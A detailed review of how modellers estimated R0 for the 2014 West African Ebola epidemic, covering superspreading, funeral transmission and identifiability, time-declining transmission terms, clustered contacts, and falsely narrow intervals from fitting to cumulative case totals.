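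Althaus, Low and colleagues (2015), in *Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria*, fitted an SEIR model to the dates on which these 20 people fell ill or died. The model started with one case and assumed that transmission fell exponentially from the third day. It gave an R0 of 9.01 and a reproduction number below 1 within 15 days of the traveller's arrival. An SEIR model can reproduce both a dozen infections from one person and a rapid end to the outbreak only if transmission starts very high and falls very quickly.

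The preprint *Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* (2014) called 9.0 "the basic reproduction number", but the abstract of the published version calls it the reproduction number of the index case, the traveller. Althaus and colleagues warned against confusing it with the values of about 1.5 to 2.5 for the countries first affected, but later reviewers listed it as Nigeria's R0.

The rest of the outbreak can be explained without an unusually high R0. Fasina and colleagues simulated it with values between 1.5 and 2.0, starting with the traveller and 12 people he had already infected. Simulations in which control measures began on the third day produced outbreaks about as large as the real one. The figure of 9 therefore reflects transmission from one very sick man in a hospital whose staff didn't know he had Ebola.

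Such an event was not especially unlikely. Althaus and colleagues calculated that, if patients infect an average of two people each, a patient has a 2.6 per cent chance of infecting nine or more when k is 1, and a 7 per cent chance when k is 0.18. A small rural outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2014 had a similar course. Althaus (2015), in *Rapid drop in the reproduction number during the Ebola outbreak*, estimated an R0 of 5.2 from its 69 cases and found that the reproduction number fell below 1 within 28 days.

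### Outbreaks that died out

Modellers studied Nigeria's outbreak because it was large enough to model. *Estimates of Outbreak Risk from New Introductions of Ebola* (Toth, Gundlapalli and colleagues, 2015) lists all seven travellers known to have carried the virus out of the three main affected countries by late April 2015. By its count, the traveller in Nigeria infected 13 people, one in Mali infected five and one in the United States infected two. The other four, in Mali, Senegal, the United States and the United Kingdom, infected nobody.

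The seven travellers infected an average of 2.9 people each, with a 90% interval of 0.6 to 6.1. The average is 6.7 if only the three who infected someone are counted. Without the Nigerian traveller, the average for the other six is 1.2. With so few travellers, the result depends mostly on a single patient and the rule for including cases.

The same selection can affect estimates for an outbreak that lasts. With an R0 of 2 and a k of 0.18, about 82 per cent of introductions die out by chance, even without intervention. The other 18 per cent produce nearly all the cases. Once these outbreaks are large, they have on average 5.6 times as many cases as a model without chance would predict from a single introduction. Their first patients infect an average of 8.7 people, which is close to the Nigerian estimate, although R0 is only 2.

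Growth then settles to the rate that R0 implies, so an early surge, like constant under-reporting, mainly affects models that fix the date and number of the first cases. If such a model has to match the case total 100 days later, a surge of this size would raise its growth rate by about 0.017 a day. For Liberia, that would raise the growth rate from 0.053 to 0.070 a day and, with the WHO interval, R0 from 2.03 to about 2.5. Fitting only the later slope of the curve avoids most of this error. Repeated introductions would also reduce it, because they make a country's case total less dependent on chance in any one chain of transmission.

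Selection also affected the district estimates. Krauer and colleagues excluded three districts because their waves were too small. In eight others they used a later wave because the earlier ones, ten in all, were too small and had failed to grow. The district estimates therefore probably overstate somewhat how readily the virus spreads when it reaches a new place.

An outbreak can grow fast at first by chance, even when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Althaus simulated outbreaks using the average of 0.95 and the dispersion parameter k of 0.18 estimated from the Guinean transmission chains. Most ended quickly, but a few passed 100 cases. A team that saw only one of these large outbreaks could easily conclude that R0 was well above 1.

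### Separating chance from real differences

Wong and colleagues tested whether published R0 estimates differed between countries. They found a significant difference when they included Nigeria but no overall difference among Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, although one pair of countries did differ. The result of the overall test therefore depended on Nigeria's outbreak of 20 cases. Variation in the modellers' methods also affected the estimates and could have hidden a real difference in transmission among the other three countries.

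Krauer and colleagues avoided this problem by using one method everywhere. They concluded that R0 varied no more between countries than within them, and reported an F statistic of 8.38 with a p-value of 0.083. These figures are inconsistent, because with 53 districts in three countries, an F of 8.38 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0007, which would be strong evidence of a difference between countries. But their model pulled each district's estimate towards its country's average, which makes countries look more distinct than they are, so the test is weak evidence in either direction.

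Romero-Severson, Ribeiro and Castro (2018) tested the effect of chance more directly in *Noise Is Not Error*. They simulated 100 epidemics with the same growth rate but randomly timed infections. When they fitted a growth curve to each, the estimated rates varied widely, especially early on. Someone who saw only the fitted rates could have mistaken this variation for real differences between places.

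They then fitted two models to the first ten weeks of Ebola cases in each district with enough data. Both allowed for reporting errors and real differences in growth between districts, but only one allowed for chance in transmission. The average growth rate was almost the same, at 0.59 a week with chance and 0.62 without, but the estimated standard deviation between districts was much smaller with chance (0.03) than without (0.16). The model with chance also fitted the data better. They calculated that chance accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation between districts after ten weeks. Under the model without chance, real differences would have accounted for 88 per cent.

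This casts doubt on the wide range in Krauer and colleagues' table, because their regression also treats departures from a district's growth curve as either counting noise or real differences in growth. But the figure of 79 per cent is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the spread in the model with chance runs from 0 to 0.15. If the spread were 0.15, real differences would account for about 87 per cent of the variation by the same formula, almost as much as in the model without chance. Romero-Severson and colleagues noted that their result does not rule out real differences. However, their model did not include superspreading, and including it would have allowed chance to explain even more.

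Some patterns in the district estimates are hard to attribute to chance alone. Neighbouring districts tended to have similar values, even across national borders. Values were high along the coast of Sierra Leone and Liberia and lower in northern Guinea. Krauer and colleagues judged this from a map but did not test it.

Faye and colleagues' transmission chains provide firmer evidence that transmission really varied, because they record where people caught the virus. In March 2014, each patient who was not a health worker infected an average of 0.4 people in hospital and 0.5 at funerals. After infection control began in April, both figures fell below 0.1. Transmission in the community halved for patients who went to hospital but didn't change for those who stayed at home. Two districts with the same virus could therefore have had different reproduction numbers because more patients in one reached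 a hospital that could isolate them.

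## How model structure changes the estimate

In Conakry, many early infections happened in hospitals and at funerals, and infections in both settings became much rarer within weeks. The standard SEIR model cannot represent these patterns because all infectious people in it are alike, they stop infecting others when they die, and the transmission rate is constant. Many modellers in 2014 therefore added separate states for hospitals and funerals, or let the transmission rate fall over time.

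If the case data and the durations of infection stay the same, adding funerals to a model usually raises R0 by a few per cent. But letting transmission fall over time can raise it several-fold, which explains most of the estimate of 8.33 for Sierra Leone.

### Infections from people who have died

Weitz and Dushoff (2015), in *Modeling Post-death Transmission of Ebola*, used an SEIRD model. This is an SEIR model with an extra state, D, for people who have died but whose bodies can still infect others. Patients who recover go straight to the removed state, while those who die spend some days in D first, until burial. R0 then has two parts:

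R0 = (transmission rate × infectious days) + (share dying × transmission rate after death × days infectious after death)

The first part is the average number of people a patient infects while alive, and the second is the average number infected by the patient's body after death.

Weitz and Dushoff assumed a latent period of 11 days, an infectious period of 6 days and a death rate of 70 per cent. They set cases to grow at 1/21 per day, a doubling time of about 15 days. An SEIR model with these durations gives an R0 of about 1.95. They then looked for combinations of the two transmission rates that would make cases in the SEIRD model grow at the same rate. The table shows three of these combinations for bodies that stay infectious for 4 days. Its R0 values come from putting the published rates into the formula.

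| Share of infections after death | Transmission rate in life, per day | Transmission rate after death, per day | R0 | R0 if all burials were safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SEIR model) | 0.33 | – | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 27% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.06 | 1.50 |
| 58% | 0.15 | 0.45 | 2.16 | 0.90 |
| 87% | 0.05 | 0.71 | 2.29 | 0.30 |

R0 rises down the table because infections from bodies happen later, which lengthens the generation interval. The interval averages 17 days for infections from a living patient and 21 days for infections from a body.

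The case counts include people who caught the virus at funerals, but the SEIR model assumes they were infected earlier than they were, which makes its estimate of R0 slightly too low. Weitz and Dushoff found the same bias when they let survivors stay infectious longer than patients who died. Calculating R0 from the growth rate and a measured serial interval should largely avoid this bias, provided the traced pairs of patients include people infected at funerals.

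The size of the bias depends on how long bodies stay infectious. Legrand and colleagues had assumed 2 days between death and burial for the Congo and Uganda outbreaks, and some modellers reused that figure in 2014. Weitz and Dushoff thought delays were likely to be longer in such a large epidemic, so they also tried 4 and 6 days. In the extreme case where every infection came from a body, R0 would be 2.15 with a 2-day delay, 2.33 with 4 days and 2.52 with 6 days.

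### What the growth of cases cannot determine

All four rows of the table produce the same growth in cases, so a modeller who has only early case counts cannot tell which row is right. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. A parameter is identifiable if only one value of it fits the data, and here many combinations of values fit equally well.

The equation that links growth to R0 shows why. For the durations in the table, it reduces to:

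infections from the living + 0.84 × infections from the dead = 1.96

Both terms are averages per case. The factor of 0.84 allows for the four-day delay, because a later infection contributes less to growth. One equation is not enough to find two unknowns. A longer series of counts would not help as long as cases kept growing at the same rate, because it would only make the 1.96 more precise.

The second unknown is the share of patients who die multiplied by the transmission rate after death and the number of days between death and burial. Halving the share who die while doubling the transmission rate after death would leave both R0 and the growth rate unchanged.

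Weitz and Dushoff found the same problem in the real data. They fitted a growth rate to the running case totals for Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, from the day each country passed 50 cases until the end of August 2014. In every country, models with very different shares of infection after death matched the counts equally well. *Stochasticity and the limits to confidence when estimating R_0 of Ebola* (2016) reports that the problem persists in models that allow for chance, where chance adds to the uncertainty about funerals.

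Models that include hospitals have even more unknowns. *Assessing parameter identifiability in compartmental dynamic models using a computational approach* counts 6 states and 15 parameters in the model by Legrand and colleagues, which several teams adapted in 2014. *Structural identifiability analysis of epidemic models based on differential equations* (2022) examines a related Ebola model with infection in the community, in hospital and after death. Even counts of new cases without noise or gaps could not determine the model's latent period or one of the rates attached to the infectious state. *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl* (2025) tested such a model, but with new cases alone the algebra was too complex for the software to finish.

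### Evidence from contact tracing

To choose between the rows of the table, modellers need to know how many people caught the virus from the dead rather than the living. Weitz and Dushoff used interviews with 701 patients from the first months of the epidemic. Of these, 67 had been in contact with someone who had died of Ebola but with no living patient, and 148 had been in contact with both. The share of patients infected by the dead is about 10 per cent if only the first group caught the virus that way, and about 30 per cent if both groups did.

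If 10 to 30 per cent of infections come from the dead, R0 is between 1.98 and 2.10 for any burial delay between 2 and 6 days, compared with 1.95 from the SEIR model. This range rules out the lower half of the table, where safe burials alone would end the epidemic, because that would require more than about 53 per cent of infections to come from the dead. With a burial delay of 4 days, safe burials would cut R0 to 1.79 if the share were 10 per cent and to 1.44 if it were 30 per cent. To end the epidemic, responders would still have to prevent 44 per cent of the remaining transmission in the first case and 31 per cent in the second.

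In *Exposure Patterns Driving Ebola Transmission in West Africa*, Agua-Agum, Ariyarajah and colleagues (2016) later analysed a much larger set of records, covering 19,618 confirmed and probable cases up to May 2015. Of these patients, 6,403 named at least one possible exposure. Among those who did, 3.9 per cent named only a funeral, 30.8 per cent named a funeral and another exposure, and 65.3 per cent did not name a funeral. The share infected at funerals was therefore between about 4 and 35 per cent, if the answers were accurate and the people who answered were typical. The upper limit was 17 per cent in Liberia, 36 per cent in Guinea and 45 per cent in Sierra Leone.

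The upper limit for all infections from the dead could be higher, because relatives also touch a body before the funeral. Agua-Agum and colleagues estimated that 44 per cent of the non-funeral exposures to people who died took place on the day of death or later, though some of these contacts may have happened in the patient's last hours. But many people who attended a funeral probably caught the virus elsewhere. Among mourners whose records show whether they touched the body, 35 per cent had not.

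Even if half of all infections came from the dead, R0 in the example would be only 2.13. Safe burials would then reduce it to 1.06, nearly enough to end the epidemic without any other measure. The remaining uncertainty about funeral transmission therefore hardly affects the estimate of R0, but it greatly affects the estimate of what burial teams could achieve.

An average share also hides large differences between funerals. Victory and colleagues traced 18 deaths in the Kissidougou outbreak to people who had attended the funeral of a midwife's assistant, along with about 100 mourners from his village and neighbouring ones. A model with a constant transmission rate after death averages such infections over all the dead.

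### Infections in hospital

Hospital admission can either reduce or increase transmission. Agua-Agum and colleagues found that patients who went to hospital were less likely than others to be named as a source of infection. But an estimated 42% (95% interval 12 to 54%) of the non-funeral exposures to these patients happened after admission. Specialised Ebola treatment units prevented exposures better than other health facilities.

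Rivers, Lofgren and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling the Impact of Interventions on an Epidemic of Ebola*, fitted a version of Legrand and colleagues' model to the running totals for Liberia and Sierra Leone. They estimated an R0 of 2.22 for Liberia, with 1.35 from community transmission, 0.53 from funerals and 0.35 from hospitals. For Sierra Leone they estimated an R0 of 1.78, with 1.11 from community transmission, 0.43 from funerals and 0.24 from hospitals.

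Rivers and colleagues had largely decided this split beforehand, because they accepted only fits in which hospitals and funerals each caused roughly a quarter of infections. They based this constraint on unpublished anecdotal reports from the field. It was a reasonable way to deal with the identifiability problem, and the funeral share of 24 per cent agrees with the contact-tracing data. However, their hospital and funeral figures are not independent evidence about where people caught the virus.

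*Transmission Dynamics and Final Epidemic Size of Ebola Virus Disease Outbreaks* also divides R0 between the community, hospitals and funerals, but chooses its parameters by running the model with 10,000 sets drawn from ranges in the literature and keeping the set that comes closest to WHO's weekly cases up to early October 2014. The best fit gives an R0 of 1.44 for the region, within a range of 0.75 to 1.92.

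A model that splits R0 by setting can give a lower estimate than one that does not. Gomes and colleagues obtained 2.1 from an SEIR model and 1.8 from a model with hospitals and funerals. Weitz and Dushoff's rule applies when the growth rate and the other durations stay fixed, so the two models probably also differed in the growth rate or one of those durations.

### Transmission that falls from the first case

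Althaus let the transmission rate fall exponentially from the day of the first case, and did not include hospitals or funerals. After t days, the rate was its initial value multiplied by exp(−k × t), where k measures how quickly control measures take effect. The published R0 is the reproduction number on day zero, before any decline.

For Sierra Leone, k was 0.0097 a day, a rate that halves transmission every 71 days. The estimated date of the first case was 23 April 2014, 34 days before the first official count. The table shows how far transmission had fallen in the model by the time the data began. The values in the last two columns come from applying Althaus's formula to the published R0 and k.

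| Country | First case in the model | k per day | R0 | Rt at the first count | Rt on 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 2 December 2013 (assumed) | 0.0023 | 1.51 | 1.17 (22 March) | 0.83 |
| Sierra Leone | 23 April 2014 (fitted) | 0.0097 | 2.53 | 1.82 (27 May) | 0.80 |
| Liberia | 14 April 2014 (fitted) | 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 (16 June) | 1.59 |

The value of 2.53 for Sierra Leone is therefore an estimate for a day before the case data begin. The model's reproduction number is 1.82 when the data start, and the higher value comes from extrapolating back along an assumed curve. For Liberia, a model with a decline fitted no better than one without, so Althaus set k to zero. The R0 of 1.59 is the average transmission over the whole period.

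The decline in Sierra Leone also explains why Althaus's estimate there was higher than the WHO team's, even though Althaus assumed a shorter interval between infections. The decline raised the estimate of R0 by more than the shorter interval lowered it.

The assumed decline was probably too strong. In Althaus's model, Rt fell below 1 around the end of May in Guinea and the end of July in Sierra Leone. The WHO team's patient records, published three weeks later, gave an average Rt of 1.81 in Guinea and 1.38 in Sierra Leone from 21 July to 31 August. The WHO team's longer interval explains part of the difference, but Rt cannot be below 1 while new cases are growing, whatever interval is used. If transmission in Sierra Leone fell more slowly than in Althaus's model, the starting value was probably also below 2.53. Althaus warned that a smooth decline could not reproduce the ups and downs in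 Guinea.

### How Sierra Leone's estimate reached 8.33

Fisman and colleagues used a formula with only two unknowns, which they called the IDEA model (for "incidence decay with exponential adjustment"). It gives the number of new cases in generation t:

new cases = (R0 / (1 + d)^t)^t

Here d is a control parameter. If d is zero, new cases multiply by R0 in every generation. If d is above zero, the damping grows with the square of t, so even a small d eventually stops the epidemic. The formula always starts with one case in generation zero.

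The best fit for Sierra Leone was an R0 of 8.33 and a d of 0.22. Fisman and colleagues assumed that each generation lasted 15 days and dated the country's first generation to 27 May 2014. The next table applies the formula, starting from a single case on that date, and compares the result with the official totals in Althaus's paper.

| Generation | Date | New cases | Total | New cases per case in the previous generation | Official total (nearest date) |
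|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 May | 1 | 1 | – | 16 (27 May) |
| 1 | 11 June | 7 | 8 | 6.8 | 95 (15 June) |
| 2 | 26 June | 31 | 39 | 4.6 | 239 (30 June) |
| 3 | 11 July | 97 | 136 | 3.1 | 386 (12 July) |
| 4 | 26 July | 200 | 336 | 2.1 | 533 (27 July) |
| 5 | 10 August | 278 | 614 | 1.4 | 730 (9 August) |
| 6 | 25 August | 260 | 874 | 0.9 | 910 (20 August) |

The formula's final total is close to the official one, but its starting total is far too low. Sierra Leone had already reported 16 cases by 27 May, when the formula gives one. "First generation" could also mean that the single case came 15 days earlier, on 12 May. The early totals are then closer (8 on 27 May and 136 on 26 June), but the final total is too high, at 1,037 cases by 25 August.

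Two assumptions seem to explain why the R0 estimate was so high. This explanation is inferred from the formula and the dates, and nobody appears to have published it.

A later start date raises the estimate because the outbreak has less time to reach the same size. If the first case occurred on 27 May and transmission did not decline, each case would have to infect 2.9 others to reach about 900 cases in six generations. If the first case occurred on 23 April, as Althaus estimated, there is time for eight generations, and each case would have to infect only 2.2 others.

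The decline term then multiplies the estimate of R0. Official totals rose by 147 between 12 and 27 July and by 250 in the next 15 days, rather than nearly tripling every 15 days, so fitting the formula requires a large d to slow the curve. But the curve must still reach about 260 new cases in generation 6, which an R0 of 2.53 would produce with no decline. With a d of 0.22, R0 has to be larger by a factor of 1.22 to the power of 6, or 3.30, and 2.53 × 3.30 is 8.33.

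Starting the model earlier, from a single case on 23 April, cuts R0 by more than 40 per cent, to 4.8, and fits the whole series better. With a d of 0.12, it gives totals of 20 on 23 May, 146 on 22 June, 503 on 22 July and 930 on 21 August. The official totals nearest those dates were 16, 158, 525 and 910.

Even 4.8 is probably too high, because the formula makes growth slow smoothly from the first generation. A smooth curve has to start very steeply to imitate the break that Chowell and Nishiura placed in early July. Fisman and colleagues had also found earlier that their formula agrees closely with a standard epidemic model when R0 is low or moderate, and 8.33 is above that range.

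Their estimate for all the countries combined was much more stable, as the full results of their eight alternative fits show.

| Assumption, all countries combined | R0 | d |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.78 | 0.009 |
| Generation time of 12 days | 1.68 | 0.009 |
| Generation time of 18 days | 1.94 | 0.013 |
| First reported cases in generation 3 | 2.19 | 0.022 |
| First reported cases in generation 7 | 1.70 | 0.011 |
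| 50% under-reporting | 1.92 | 0.013 |
| 100% under-reporting | 2.02 | 0.015 |
| Laboratory-confirmed cases only | 1.74 | 0.011 |
| Deaths only | 1.66 | 0.008 |

The starting date has the largest effect here too. The main analysis treats the first reported cases, in March, as the fifth generation of the outbreak. Treating them as the third raises R0 to 2.19 and more than doubles d. For Sierra Leone, Fisman and colleagues assumed an even shorter period before the first reports, of at most one generation. Allowing for under-reporting also raises R0, because the modelled outbreak must grow from one case to a higher total in the same time.

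In most rows, a higher R0 comes with a higher d. The two parameters partly offset each other, much like infection before and after death in the SEIRD model, so a range of combinations fitted the counts approximately. The estimates of both parameters fell as Fisman and colleagues added later generations to the data. Their R0 estimate was close to Althaus's for Liberia, where neither fit included a decline in transmission, but the two studies disagreed for Guinea and Sierra Leone, where both fits included one.

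### Curves fitted to the whole epidemic

The problem remains even with more data if the model still has to extrapolate back to the start. Liu, Tang and Xiao (2015), in *Model Selection and Evaluation Based on Emerging Infectious Disease Data Sets*, used running totals up to May 2015, long after the peak. They compared four S-shaped growth curves and calculated R0 from the initial growth rate of the best one, with a generation interval of 12 days. The results were 1.21 for Guinea, 1.90 for Sierra Leone and 3.02 for Liberia.

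For Liberia, the Richards model fitted far better than the other three curves. In this model, the daily growth rate of the running total of cases is r × (1 − (total / final size)^q). The fitted r was 0.092 a day and q was 0.23. The published reproduction number of 3.02 corresponds to this r, which is the growth rate when there are practically no cases. Because q is so small, growth slows almost at once. The formula gives a rate of 0.060 a day at 100 cases and 0.038 at 1,000, which Liu and colleagues' method would convert to reproduction numbers of 2.1 and 1.6.

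They attributed the high Liberian value mainly to large revisions of the country's case counts, which may well have contributed. They also converted the growth rate r to R0 with exp(r × m), which gives the upper limit on R0 for a mean interval of m days. Their comparison with earlier work is somewhat confusing because they quote the WHO team's Rt values, such as 1.38 for Sierra Leone, as estimates of R0.

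### Local outbreaks that grew more slowly

Althaus attributed the decline in transmission to control measures, while Fisman and colleagues left its cause open. Overlap between people's contacts could also explain the decline. SEIR models assume uniform mixing, under which cases grow exponentially until responders act or the virus has infected a large part of the population.

Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2015), in *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic*, examined weekly case counts for districts with at least 100 cases. In 22 districts and similar areas, cases grew more slowly than exponentially for at least three generations of infection, or about six weeks. Cumulative cases fitted growth in proportion to time, or to the square of time, better than exponential growth. National totals still looked roughly exponential for long periods, partly because the virus kept reaching new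 districts, on average every 10 days in Sierra Leone and every 13 days in Guinea and Liberia.

If the cumulative number of cases grows with the square of time, its doubling time gets longer every day. It is about 10 days on day 30, 21 days on day 60 and 31 days on day 90. If a modeller calculated the growth rate from the cumulative count on those days and converted it with the WHO serial interval, the resulting reproduction numbers would be 2.4, 1.6 and 1.4. None would be a true R0, because the conversion assumes steady exponential growth. The estimate would depend on the day of the analysis even if neither the virus nor people's behaviour had changed.

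Chowell and colleagues considered two explanations for slower-than-exponential growth. People may have become more careful as the outbreak went on, or infections may have stayed within clusters of relatives, neighbours and carers who shared the same contacts. In a simple grid where each person can infect only four neighbours, the outbreak spreads outward as a wave, and total cases grow with the square of time. The second explanation fits Guéckédou better, because growth there was already slower than exponential before anyone had recognised the outbreak. Reporting delays could have made growth look slower than exponential in some places, but are unlikely to have done so in all 22.

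Modellers could hardly have known this in August 2014. According to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, WHO's district data became public only in November, after the main surge.

### Clustered contacts and a single R0

Kiskowski (2014), in *A Three-Scale Network Model for the Early Growth Dynamics*, showed how much of the difference between countries clustering could explain. The model places people in "households" of 16, which stand for everyone who might have close contact with a patient, including extended family, mourners and nurses. Each household also mixes with neighbouring households. An infected person surrounded by susceptible people infects 1.8 others in the household and 0.55 in the wider community, so R0 is about 2.35.

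Kiskowski kept these numbers the same in all three countries and changed only the community size. Communities of 9 households for Guinea, 33 for Sierra Leone and 51 for Liberia reproduced the case totals from March to August 2014. Under this model, the countries would have had the same R0, and their epidemics would have grown at different speeds because people mixed more widely in some than in others.

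In a model where patients in the same chain of transmission often share contacts, transmission slows even without control measures, because the second patient cannot infect someone who already has the virus. By 22 August, the average number of people each case infected had fallen to 1.03 in Guinea, 1.10 in Sierra Leone and 1.17 in Liberia.

Kiskowski presented the result as a proof of principle, and the evidence doesn't support more than that. Other combinations of household size and transmission fitted about as well, so this model also has an identifiability problem. Its prediction that growth would become linear soon failed. Guinea had 823 cases on 3 September, but the model predicted 623. To match the later counts, Kiskowski had to add a second outbreak in Guinea and three separate ones in Liberia. These additions are consistent with the virus reaching new communities, but a model with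 enough extra outbreaks could fit almost any curve.

With clustering, R0 no longer determines how much transmission responders must prevent to stop an epidemic growing. By the usual formula, they must prevent 57 per cent if R0 is 2.35. In Kiskowski's model of Liberia, however, each case infected an average of only 1.17 others by August, so a much smaller reduction might have stopped growth. It would still have to exceed the 15 per cent that the formula gives for 1.17, because each infection prevented leaves another susceptible person for later patients to infect.

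### Why different models gave similar values of R0

Wong and colleagues grouped the published estimates by whether each model included a hospital state, a funeral state, both or neither, and found little sign that this choice affected the estimate. The median R0 was 1.49 for models with only a hospital state, 1.80 with only a funeral state, 1.78 with both and 1.73 with neither. None of these differences was statistically significant.

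Weitz and Dushoff's equation predicts that if 10 to 30 per cent of infections come from the dead, adding a funeral state should raise R0 by 0.02 to 0.15, depending on the burial delay. The difference between the medians of 1.80 and 1.73 is within that range, but far too small to detect among studies that also used different countries, dates and durations. Wong and colleagues' counts imply that at most five models had only a hospital state and four had only a funeral state, so the low median of 1.49 is weak evidence about the effect of including hospitals.

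Wong and colleagues also did not group the models by whether transmission declined over time. Whether a model included this decline changed the R0 estimate most, and accounted for the estimates of 2.53 and 8.33.

The SEIRD example shows how models fitted to the same data can give similar values of R0 but disagree about the effect of control measures. The data fix the infections from the living plus 0.84 times the infections from the dead at 1.96. R0 is the unweighted sum of the two, so it can vary only between 1.96 and 2.33. The infections from the living alone can be anything from zero to 1.96, and this number determines whether safe burials would end the epidemic.

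Legrand and colleagues, for example, estimated the same R0 of 2.7 for outbreaks in Congo and Uganda. Preventing all infections at funerals would have reduced R0 to 0.9 in Congo, enough to end the outbreak. It would have barely reduced R0 in Uganda, because nearly all transmission there was in the community. However, the estimates of funeral and community transmission were so uncertain that this difference between the outbreaks may not be real.

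Models with separate settings can also show effects that an SEIR model cannot. In Rivers and colleagues' model for Sierra Leone, sending more patients to hospital without better infection control slightly increased the number of cases. For Liberia, they estimated that hospitalising every patient would lower R0 from 2.22 to 1.89. Adding safe burials for patients who died in hospital and a 75 per cent cut in hospital transmission would lower it to 1.72. These predictions depend directly on the shares that Rivers and colleagues took from field reports.

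Models that give different estimates of an effect's size may still identify the same measure as the most effective. Li, Bjornstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, ran 37 published Ebola models with the same five interventions. The projected numbers of cases varied widely, but the ranking of the interventions was fairly consistent, and reducing transmission at funerals and in the community usually ranked highest. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* tests four voting rules, with the same 37 models as voters. All four rules selected the intervention that also ranked first when the projections were averaged.

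This agreement is useful to a planner who can carry out only one measure. It is weaker evidence than agreement among 37 independent studies, because many of the models shared a structure and some used parameters from the same earlier papers. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best measure would be enough to end the epidemic.

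## Why many stated intervals were too narrow

For Guinea, Althaus estimated an R0 of 1.51, with a 95% interval of 1.50 to 1.52. In *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa*, the WHO Ebola Response Team estimated 1.71, with an interval of 1.44 to 2.01, about 28 times as wide. The two estimates are consistent under the WHO interval, which contains 1.51, but not under Althaus's, which excludes 1.71.

The WHO interval was justifiably wide because the team used only Guinean patients who fell ill up to 30 March 2014, when the official total was about 120 cases. Althaus used data up to 20 August, when the total was 607. Random variation alone makes a count of 607 uncertain by about 4 per cent, so Althaus's interval of less than 1 per cent on either side of 1.51 is hard to believe. Much of the false precision probably came from fitting the model to running totals of cases.

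### How running totals create false precision

To calculate an interval for R0, a modeller finds the value that fits the data best, then tries higher and lower values until the fit becomes clearly worse. That threshold depends on how noisy the data seem. If the reported counts scatter widely around the fitted curve, many values of R0 fit acceptably and the interval is wide. The interval is narrow when the counts lie close to the curve, because even a small change in R0 then produces a misfit that chance can't explain.

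The usual calculation assumes that the errors in different counts are independent. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, point out that running totals break this assumption. Suppose health workers miss 10 cases one week and nobody adds them later. In a series of new cases, only that week's count is wrong. In a series of running totals, that week's total and every later one are 10 too low. If the error in week s is e(s), then:

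error in the total for week t = e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t)

The cumulative totals for weeks 20 and 21 share the errors from the first 20 weeks. If the weekly errors are independent and equally variable, the errors in these two totals have a correlation of 0.98, so the later total adds very little evidence. A calculation that assumes the totals are independent uses most of the same evidence twice.

Althaus's data show how large the effect can be. The fit assumed that each case total followed a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Guinea's series has 53 totals, which add up to about 16,500. Eight of them, from 30 June to 20 July, lie between 406 and 415, and the total rose by only two cases in that time. The fit therefore treated the series as if it held about as much information on the height of the curve as 16,500 separate cases, 27 times the real number. That alone would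 make an interval for the height about five times too narrow.

Running totals also hide noise. In the six weeks to 7 September 2014, Liberia's weekly new cases were about 139, 66, 241, 275, 216 and 389, according to figures that King and colleagues read off a WHO report. The running totals were 350, 416, 657, 931, 1,147 and 1,536. New cases halved in one week and more than tripled in the next, but a smooth curve passes fairly close to all six totals. A modeller who sees only the totals will conclude that the counts are accurate and the model fits well.

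Many early models were also deterministic, meaning that the same parameters always produce the same epidemic. When modellers fit such a model, they attribute every gap between the curve and the data to counting errors. In a real epidemic, chance in transmission causes part of that gap. A stochastic model allows for this by drawing infections and recoveries at random, so one set of parameters can produce many different epidemics.

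### A test on simulated epidemics

King and colleagues tested the effect of running totals on simulated epidemics, for which they knew the true R0. They generated the data with a stochastic SEIR model in which R0 was 1.4, the average incubation period was 11.4 days and the average infectious period was 7 days. Each epidemic began with 10 infected people in a population the size of Guinea's, and 20 per cent of cases were reported.

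One study simulated 500 datasets, each 39 weeks long, at each of three levels of reporting noise. For a week with an expected count of 100, the standard deviation of the reported count was 10 at the lowest level, 46 at the middle level and 71 at the highest. The study then fitted a deterministic SEIR model to each dataset twice, once using weekly new cases and once using running totals.

The central estimates of R0 varied considerably between datasets, but they were about right on average whether the fits used new cases or running totals, because the running total of an exponentially growing series soon grows at the same rate as the series itself. The intervals from running totals were much narrower than those from new cases, and far too narrow. Nominal 99% intervals from running totals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. Fits to running totals also greatly underestimated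 the reporting noise, which fits to new cases recovered.

King and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary least squares, a simpler and very common fitting method. The intervals from running totals again contained the true value far too rarely. In both tests, the fitted model had the right structure and durations of infection. Modellers working on the real epidemic could not be sure of either, so their intervals may have been even less reliable.

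Ignoring chance in transmission can also make intervals for the growth rate too narrow. *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* describes 400 simulated SEIR epidemics with the same true growth rate. Intervals from a simple S-shaped curve, the logistic, contained that rate only 43 per cent of the time. Intervals from the more flexible Richards curve were wider and contained it 65 per cent of the time.

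### Fits to the West African data

King and colleagues also fitted their models to weekly cases from WHO's report of 1 October 2014. They could not estimate the share of cases that were reported, because different shares fitted the data equally well when combined with different starting numbers. They therefore fixed the share at 20 per cent.

The central estimates were nearly the same whether the models used new cases or running totals. They were 1.2 for Guinea and 1.3 for Sierra Leone with either kind of data, and for Liberia they were 1.9 with new cases and 2.0 with running totals. The intervals differed more. Liberia's narrowed from 1.7–2.2 with new cases to 1.9–2.1 with running totals. Sierra Leone's narrowed from 1.2–1.4 with a stochastic model and new cases to 1.25–1.31 with a deterministic model and running totals.

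King and colleagues fitted both types of model to both kinds of data to separate the two causes. For Liberia, the stochastic and deterministic models gave the same interval when fitted to the same data, so nearly all the narrowing came from using running totals. The choice between the two types of model matters more for forecasts, where the effects of chance build up over time.

One study checked whether its fitted stochastic models could produce data like the real data by simulating 500 epidemics from each model. It then calculated the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each week's cases and the previous week's. For Guinea, Liberia and the three countries combined, the real correlation was higher than in almost all the simulations. The models therefore produced more erratic weekly counts than the epidemic did.

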